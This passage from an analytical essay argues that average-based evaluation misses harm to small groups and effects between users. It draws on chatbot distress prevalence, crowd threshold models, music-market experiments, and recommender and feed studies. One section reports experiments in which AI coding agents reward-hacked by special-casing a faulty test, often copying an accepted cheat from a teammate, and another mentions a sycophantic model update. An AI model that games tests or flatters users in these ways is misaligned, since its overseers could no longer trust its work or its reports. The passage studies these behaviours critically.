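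OpenAI did not publish data on which users the update affected, so we can't tell whether the harm was concentrated in a small group. Its description sounds more like the general shift that Zhang and colleagues produced than like targeting of particular users. OpenAI noticed that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. The role of memory deserves further study, because the notes in the experiment by Williams and colleagues worked much like a memory.

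Improvements for a small group can be just as hard to detect. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT notice risks that become clear only over time, such as signs of self-harm spread over many messages. OpenAI found that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. A developer who kept only features that raised average preference would have had no reason to keep the summaries.

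### How many users may be at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

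The 0.05% figure also includes messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The shares of messages are all lower than the shares of users, so a test that averages over messages would give these problems even less weight than one that averages over people.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% about 1.2 million. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (November 2026), a Chinese news report, quoted Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, as saying that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users. At the 2025 rates, that would be 840,000 and 1.8 million people, but the rates may be different now because both the users and the model have changed. In November 2026, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still relied on the 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning.

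OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 80% of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and more than 40% of those flags would be wrong. The categories also overlap, so we can't add them to get the number of people at risk.

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. These are shares of conversations, so we can't compare them directly with OpenAI's shares of users. Moderate or severe risks varied widely by topic. They appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle,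 but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total.

None of these prevalence figures shows that a chatbot caused anyone's distress. Some people in any large population have psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and they may turn to a chatbot because they are already struggling. The 0.15% figure could be the same whether ChatGPT made suicidal users worse, helped them or had no effect. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without access to the chatbot, or with access to different versions of it.

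Clinical reports have the same limitation. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at a large medical centre in which 61% of "AI psychosis" cases were patients in their first episode of psychosis. This suggests that clinicians should pay particular attention to these patients, but we can't work out their risk without knowing how many first-episode patients use chatbots without harm.

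OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65–80% in these areas. This is evidence that developers can change how a model responds to a small group of users once they measure those responses separately. The estimate does not measure how the users fared afterwards. The clinicians who judged the responses also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

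### When the average is good enough

The mean looked useless in the threshold example partly because everyone had the same limit. Suppose instead that people's limits are spread evenly between 0 and 60 hours a week and are unrelated to how much they use the assistant. Someone who spends 2 hours then has a 2-in-60 chance of being past their limit, and someone who spends 51 hours has a 51-in-60 chance. Each extra hour adds the same risk, so average use exactly predicts the number of users harmed, which is now about 33,000 per million for both assistants.

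Differences between people can therefore make the combined effect smoother, as they did for Kirman's machine buyers with different price limits. The mean also works well if people's use doesn't vary much, because even a curved relationship is nearly straight over a short range. How well the mean works depends on whether the people who use an assistant most are unusually sensitive to it, and whether the average risk rises steadily with use. Developers could check both if they recorded outcomes as well as hours of use.

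The mean can also predict well when the affected group contributes little to the total. If an assistant saves 0.07% of office workers an hour a week less than it saves the others, ignoring that group changes the estimated average by about 2.5 seconds a week. This resembles approximate aggregation, in which poor households hardly affected the capital stock because they owned so little of it. But a small group can still account for much of the total. The 51-hour users in the example are 2% of the population and account for 51% of the hours, so a developer who tried to maximise total use would have a strong incentive to keep them.

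Whether harm to a few users lowers average welfare depends on how severe it is. Suppose a new version of a chatbot helps 99.93% of users and harms the other 0.07%. Average welfare falls only if the harm to each affected person is more than about 1,400 times the benefit to each of the others. A psychotic episode could easily be more than 1,400 times as bad as a friendlier tone is good. This is less clear if the benefit to each of the others is having a serious illness caught early. A developer may also decide that no average benefit justifies severe harm to a few people, and a later section considers training methods that put a limit on such harm.

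## Users who influence one another

In the last section, each person's outcome depended only on that person's own use of an assistant. The third premise is that this is true in general, because users do not affect one another. The premise can fail if people imitate others, so that one person's choice changes someone else's. It can also fail if the outcome that matters is a property of the whole group, such as how varied its writing is. Even people who never meet can produce such an outcome, and rating a single person's work does not measure it.

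Averages can still be useful when people interact. Suppose a new version of an assistant raises a lone user's weekly use by $d$ hours, and each person also adds $b$ hours for every hour that average use rises. If everyone gets the new version, average use rises by

$$\frac{\bar d}{1 - \bar b}$$

where $\bar d$ and $\bar b$ are averages over all users and $\bar b$ is between −1 and 1. If $\bar d$ is 1 hour and $\bar b$ is 0.5, average use rises by 2 hours. If $\bar b$ is −0.5, because people lose interest in something that everyone else is using, it rises by only 40 minutes. Users can differ in both numbers, and only the averages matter. But an A/B test on a small share of users measures only $\bar d$, because it hardly changes average use.

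This formula holds only if people respond in proportion to what others do. Many choices are all-or-nothing, and for those the average can be a very poor predictor.

### A crowd with one person changed

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices that depend on how many others have already made them, such as whether to join a strike or a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

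If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. Observing each person alone would not distinguish the crowds either, since one person in 100 would riot in both cases.

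To predict the outcome, we need the whole distribution of thresholds. If $F(r)$ is the share of people with a threshold of $r$ or lower, and $r_t$ is the share rioting at time $t$, then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

The riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. In the second crowd this happens at 1%, because nobody has a threshold of exactly 1.

The evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six of the 100 people riot, but just above that value, nearly all of them do. A small increase in variance can therefore change the outcome completely, whereas in the previous section a little more variance in hours of use changed the estimated harm only slightly.

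Real people don't always follow their thresholds, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this inconsistency can make a crowd easier to predict. They randomly drew thresholds for 100 crowds of 100 people from the normal distribution at Granovetter's critical point. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the crowds rioted almost completely and the rest stalled. When people occasionally departed from their thresholds, with an average error rate of 3%, someone usually acted early where the riot would have stalled, and every crowd was rioting within 25 steps. Groups of ten remained hard to predict. In some larger groups that would never have started rioting without errors, the errors made the outcome less certain.

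The outcome in an app with millions of users therefore probably doesn't depend on one person's threshold, the way it does in Granovetter's first example. But a predictable outcome need not match what the average person is inclined to do. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulation, the average person wants to see 25 others riot before joining in, yet everybody ends up rioting.

### The same songs in eight worlds

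Such models are hard to test on real hit songs or popular apps, because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same market several times. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

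The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the other, they also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second condition into eight "worlds", each showing only its own downloads. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the worlds could differ only through chance and the influence of early choices on later ones.

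Social information made success more unequal, with downloads more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than in the independent condition. It also made success less predictable, since a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, where the website listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

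The independent condition resembles pooled feedback in that many people judge the same items without seeing one another's choices. Its results predicted success on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. More data about the songs or the listeners would not have removed this uncertainty, because the songs were the same in every world and the listeners were random samples of the same group. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people also see advertising and reviews. Their participants could take part only once and could not discuss the songs.

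### When a crowd corrects itself

An early lead does not always last. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 people a version of the music market with the popularity figures reversed. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), van de Rijt reanalysed that experiment and others and found that the better options were usually catching up.

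Suppose a share $p$ of people have so far chosen an inferior option A over a better option B. A keeps its share only if the next person chooses it with probability at least $p$. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose A if they saw no one else's choice, but by chance 95% of the first group chose it. If people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of the next group choose A. The overall share falls to 75%, so the following group sees weaker support for A and only 45% of them choose it. B eventually becomes the more popular option, even though the crowd influences everyone.

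Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity fit this pattern. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the actors 37% of the time. Because that is far less than 100%, the error would shrink if it passed from one group to the next, although the result is often cited as proof of the power of social pressure. When one other person gave the right answer, agreement with the wrong one fell to 9%.

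In the Music Lab data, the gap between a song's popularity and its quality narrowed during the trials and still seemed to be narrowing when the trials ended. Van de Rijt then ran an experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option eventually took a stable lead in every trial. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* reports an experiment by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues that also suggests social influence does not have to make a market unpredictable.

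In this work, the "better" option is the one more people would choose without social information. So when a crowd corrects itself, it returns to roughly what pooled independent judgements would have predicted. This is encouraging for developers, but Van de Rijt excludes cases where people can't easily find unpopular options, where an option becomes more useful as others adopt it, and where people punish those who disagree. The first case is common online, as the next section explains. Correction can also take a long time, so a harmful fashion may do its damage before it fades.

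### Good stories that are too much alike

Average ratings miss the value of diversity even if nobody imitates anyone. Suppose ten students all write poems that compare time to a river, ten others each choose a different image, and readers give every poem 8 out of 10. Both groups have the same average rating, but most people would rather read the second collection. A reward model that scores one response at a time can't detect this difference, because variety is a property of the whole set of responses.

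Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an early result of this kind in 2024, in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*. They asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories better on average, but those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

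Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, doubted that using different models would do much to help writers avoid this. They gave 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations, to more than 70 language models, and described 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times. They compared numerical representations of the answers' meanings and scored their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

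Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 independent human judgements for each response in a set. Reward models matched these judgements less well when responses were of similar overall quality but divided the annotators. This is another reason to doubt that a single score can preserve variety, although it doesn't prove that reward models caused the similarity. The researchers mention shared training data and text generated by other models as possible causes.

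Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found several weaknesses in this work. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But the answers also included a long tail of other images, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

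Their more important objection concerns the baseline. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same request will always look more alike, since they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of them had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains beyond this baseline.

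Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, and people might also mention rivers often. Doshi and Hauser had a human comparison group, which makes their result better evidence that AI help reduces variety, but they tested only one kind of writing. Users also add their own details to requests, so their finished emails and essays may vary more than the answers in these tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which suggests that developers could recover some variety without training a new model.

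### Better for each employer, worse for both

Sharing a tool can also reduce the quality of decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that more accurate software for ranking job applicants can make employers worse off when all of them adopt it.

In a small example, two employers each want to hire one of three applicants, one of whom is much better than the others. The employers choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant who is still available. A human recruiter ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. For the ranking software, the figures are 70%, 15% and 15%. Two recruiters make mistakes independently, but the software gives both employers the same ranking. The table shows one employer's chance of hiring the best applicant.

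| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses a recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Employer uses the software | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each employer is better off with the software, whatever its rival does. But when both adopt it, each employer's chance of hiring the best applicant falls from 44% to 42.5%, so the chance that either of them hires that applicant falls from 88% to 85%.

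This happens because the second employer loses an independent opinion. If the first recruiter overlooks the best applicant, a different recruiter has a 70% chance of choosing that applicant from the two who remain. If the software overlooks the best applicant, the second employer uses the same flawed list and has only a 50% chance.

A trial at one company would have accurately measured a gain of 6.5 percentage points, but only for using the software while the rival still uses a recruiter. However, if the software ranked the best applicant first more than 76% of the time, with its errors still split evenly, the two employers would do better together by sharing it than by relying on their recruiters.

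### AI agents that copy a cheat

Developers increasingly let AI agents, which plan and use tools with little human direction, work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether such agents learn to cheat from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models, and fixed each experiment's design and main comparisons in advance.

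The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of each solution contained a wrong answer, so correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. It could also cheat, for instance by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer, though the instructions explicitly forbade this. In team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled as accepted or rejected by the system.

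The table gives results for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, from three of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by another AI model | 34% |

The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated. This may be partly because the record showed agents a method that passed the test. The label also mattered, since in another experiment adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

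Cheating could also start without an example. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 44% cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was programmed to cheat, and the record had no labels. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds in networks where honest agents stayed silent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. This gap may partly reflect differences between networks, such as how easy a problem was to cheat on, so the experiments that randomly varied the record are better evidence of cause and effect.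 On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These results show that testing a single agent can badly mispredict how the same model behaves in a team. Someone who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have expected about 7% of agents to cheat. The model did not change between the tests, so the difference came from what it was shown. A useful safety test should include other agents' work and any labels the real system would attach to it.

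Other models behaved differently. After seeing one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that this ranking may not hold elsewhere, because another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

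The experiments have limits even as evidence about AI agents. All the tasks involved programming with one faulty test, most experiments used a single model, and Vaid usually supplied the first cheat. They provide no direct evidence about human users, since nobody in them was deciding whether to trust a chatbot or adopt its opinions. A team of agents can also consist of copies of one model, which are likely to respond to the same cue in the same way, whereas people differ in their habits and in what they have to lose.

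### Whether good behaviour adds up

Two papers from 2026 make the broader claim that AI systems that serve each person well may still serve society badly. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, writes that alignment, meaning that a system behaves as people intend, "does not compose", so systems that are aligned separately may form a group that isn't. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which calls for language models designed around long-term well-being, argue that companies optimise each user's satisfaction and check the effects on society only afterwards, if at all.

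Anderson and colleagues support this mainly by citing other work, but their description fits OpenAI's account of how it approved the GPT-4o update. The music market and Vaid's agents also show that interaction can change behaviour. If the claim is only that good individual behaviour doesn't guarantee a good collective outcome, one counterexample is enough, such as the hiring software. It gives each employer a more accurate ranking, but both end up worse off.

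Großmann goes further and expects harm from interactions to become a major problem. The evidence for this is weaker. In one study that Großmann cites, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical principles less well. In another, pressure to conform pushed groups of agents toward the opposite of their default position. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

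Vaid's experiments leave the same gap. The model that copied most readily also cheated occasionally when it worked alone, so its teammates did not corrupt a well-behaved agent. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule both when it worked alone and when it saw a cheat. Its good individual behaviour carried over to a group, though this is only one model on one kind of task. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to start with agents that behave well across many situations and see how often they go wrong in groups.

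Interaction can also reduce harm when people or agents notice mistakes and tell one another. In one of Vaid's experiments without acceptance labels, a warning from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 out of 84 to 18. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the record had no labels.

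## Recommender systems that reshape the preferences they measure

The fourth premise is that deployment leaves preferences and the user population unchanged. Recommender systems, which select the videos, posts or products each person sees, have a much longer record on this point than chat assistants. Platforms train them on clicks, viewing time and ratings. But people can only click on what they see, so the data for each new version depend partly on what the last one recommended. This is a feedback loop, in which a system changes the behaviour it is later trained on.

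A loop like this can mislead a platform even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose half the users of a video app rate it 8 out of 10, the other half rate it 3, and a tenth of the remaining unhappy users leave each month. After ten months the average rating has risen from 5.5 to 6.7, although the app has not improved for anyone. Satisfied users now make up 74% of the total, up from 50%, so the next version will learn mostly from them.

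### Stable models and best models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data people generate once that model is in use, and ℓ for the size of an error. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data it brings about:

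$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produced gives the same model.

One of the paper's examples, adapted here to videos, shows the difference. Without the platform's influence, 60% of one type of viewer and 40% of another would watch a thriller. The platform promotes the thriller to people it expects to watch it, so each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the share who watch by 0.3 points. The first model predicts 60% for the keener group, and after its release 63% of them watch. The retrained model predicts 63%, and 63.9% watch. With further retraining, the figures settle at 64.3%, where the prediction matches behaviour, so this model is stable.

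But another model would have a lower risk. If the platform predicted 75% for the keener group and 25% for the other, the true figures would be 67.5% and 32.5%. The predictions would be exaggerated, but the viewers would be easier to predict, and the average squared error would fall from 0.230 to 0.225. "Optimal" here means best for whoever wants accurate predictions. The definition doesn't require viewers to be better off, and the optimal model pushes the two groups further apart than the stable one does.

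Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point) and small changes to the model don't change the data too much. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close, but in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that a stable model can be far from optimal and develop methods that reduce performative risk directly.

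A developer who keeps retraining until the model stops changing may therefore have found only a stable point. The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data no matter when a platform releases it. This is a strong assumption because people remember what they have seen and keep the habits they formed.

### Tastes that drift apart around a fixed mean

Suppose a platform has two equally large groups of users, one that likes a certain kind of political video (a taste of +1) and one that dislikes it (−1). The recommender shows people more of what they already like, and in each round both groups' tastes move 10% further from zero. After ten rounds, their tastes are about +2.6 and −2.6, because $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$.

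The mean is 0 at the start and still 0 after ten rounds, while the distance between the groups grows from 2 to 5.2. A representative user with average tastes would have been indifferent to these videos throughout, and a survey that reported only the average would have shown no change. If only the positive group had drifted, the mean would have risen to 0.8. A change in the average can therefore reveal a loop, but a steady average doesn't rule one out.

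The example also depends heavily on the 10% rule, because nothing in it ever stops the drift. After twenty rounds the groups would be at ±6.7. Suppose instead that friends, work and other media pull people back toward their original taste, closing 30% of the gap in each round. The positive group's taste μ then follows

$$\mu_{t+1} = 1.1\,\mu_t - 0.3\,(\mu_t - 1)$$

and never gets past 1.5. The same recommender causes either a runaway split or a modest one, depending on how firmly people's tastes are anchored outside the platform.

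### What the simulations assume about users

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, found a harmful feedback loop even though users' tastes never changed. They simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. Each user chose one item per step, based on its appeal and its place in the recommended list. An item in tenth place had to be about six times as appealing as the top item to be equally likely to be chosen. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes.

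The researchers measured homogeneity by pairing each user with the user the recommender considered most similar, then calculating how much the items they had consumed overlapped. People with similar tastes should like some of the same things, so the benchmark was the overlap under ideal recommendations. When the researchers trained each recommender only once, users became slightly too similar for a while and then returned to the benchmark. When they retrained at every step, excess similarity kept growing under all four common methods, without a matching gain in utility. Recommending whatever was popular had the largest effect across the whole community. The users who did worst compared with the ideal generally had the most excess overlap.

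The loop arises because the recommender treats a click as evidence of taste, even though the item's position partly caused the click. In an early test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to account for this, which raised utility and reduced homogeneity. So part of the damage in their model comes from ignoring the loop, and a developer who records what each user was shown could correct for some of it. The loop may also affect some groups more than others. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) reports another simulation, in which existing bias grew more for women, who made up a minority of the users and gave a minority of the ratings.

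*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a single user whose interest in an item can rise after a click and fall when the user sees the item without clicking. The drift rule in the two-group example is a simple case of this model. The paper proves that if the item keeps appearing, interest will eventually pass any limit in one direction or the other, provided that strong interest always has some chance of growing stronger and strong dislike some chance of deepening. If the average push toward the extremes also stays above a fixed minimum and no single step is too large, interest never returns to moderate levels.

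They then simulated five recommenders for 5,000 steps, showing the user five items at a time. Each response changed the user's interest by at most 0.01. Under every recommender except a random one, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. The recommender that knew which items were the most reinforcing narrowed interests fastest, followed by one that knew the user's current interests exactly. Two algorithms that had to learn from clicks were slower, so better predictions sped up the narrowing. Random recommendations only delayed it, because in this model the user's reactions cause it. The researchers suggest adding new items continually and limiting how often anyone sees the same one.

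Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) objected in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a person's reaction to one film to predict their reaction to similar ones. They studied matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts liking from how well the two lists match. In their model, users like an item slightly more than predicted when the prediction is favourable, and slightly less when it is unfavourable. This effect fades once an opinion is strong.

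Kalimeris and colleagues prove that a user's preferences stay fixed only if the user has none, and that any preference, however slight, grows at every step. In their simulations, a user with an initial leaning toward a rare type of content received more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the items. Borderline items linked ordinary content to the rare type.

The proof depends on the model's definition of taste, in which a user's true preference is always the system's current estimate plus a small shift in the same direction. There is no independent taste for the estimate to approach, so each time the system corrects its estimate, the user's preference moves further. Some people may behave like this with unfamiliar music or an issue they have never thought about, but it is less plausible for someone with a firm religious belief or thirty years of voting for the same party.

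Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They chose users for whom more than a quarter of the videos seen over a week showed borderline nudity, which Facebook allowed. For three weeks they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for one group of 37,000 users and left the scores unchanged for another group of the same size. The gap in exposure between the groups widened over time, and likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2% in the treated group. The recommender had apparently been showing these users more of this material than suited them. The experiment does not show that their tastes changed, because lowering the scores would reduce exposure even if tastes stayed the same.

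### What people click and what they say they want

On Twitter, now X, engagement poorly predicted what people said they wanted from political posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten posts from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

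The table shows how the engagement-based posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a unit based on how much the ratings usually vary).

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, as an out-group of the author | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
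| Wanting to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political only | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own tests, the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform. A company that judged the two feeds by time spent would therefore have picked the engagement-based one, even though people wanted its political posts less.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's posts, about twenty, by how much that person wanted to see them. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, mainly because it dropped posts from the other political side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want can therefore remove some hostility while making a feed more one-sided, although a larger pool of posts might have included more civil ones from the other side.

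This study compares two feeds at one moment, so it can't show whether either feed changed anyone's tastes. Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

### YouTube and the limits of a short session

Early critics of YouTube feared that it led people toward ever more extreme videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of them with mostly far-right news habits, from a large panel of American web users. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that history. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched, while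 the others followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history.

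This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender, at least since the company changed it in 2019, doesn't push ordinary viewers toward extremes. But the method measures only how recommendations respond to viewing. It can't measure how recommendations change viewers' opinions, because bots have none. The real viewers may also have acquired some of their tastes from earlier recommendations.

Audits that use bots to follow recommendations blindly can also misrepresent what people do. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) considers why some of these audits found a drift toward extreme content that researchers did not see in real users' records. In its simulation, users choose among the recommendations according to their own preferences, and extreme topics appeal strongly to only a few people. A recommender may then offer extreme items to many users who ignore them.

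Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the other half of the loop in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations shared the slant of the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. The fourth experiment assigned people to video sequences that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

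The slanted lists changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes watching, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, susceptible groups. In an earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), Liu, Baum and colleagues also note practical limits to how small an effect an academic experiment can detect. The result is evidence against large, immediate effects on most viewers, but provides little evidence about a slow feedback loop.

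### Changing the feeds of real users

Longer trials on real platforms have mostly found small effects on attitudes, with some important exceptions. During the 2020 American election, researchers showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that these users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarisation (warmth toward one's own party compared with the other).

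*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related 2020 experiment in which researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. This substantially changed the political content those users saw and made them less active, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

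A more targeted change did have an effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and moved them up or down the feed. According to *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, Scimex's summary for journalists, the resulting shift in polarisation was as large as one that had previously taken at least three years. The trial shows that a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents within days. It doesn't show whether the change lasts, and because the researchers chose which posts to move, it doesn't show whether ordinary training would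 produce the same change.

In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment turned the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

| Effect compared with people who kept their feed | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
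|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative opinions on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Share following any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

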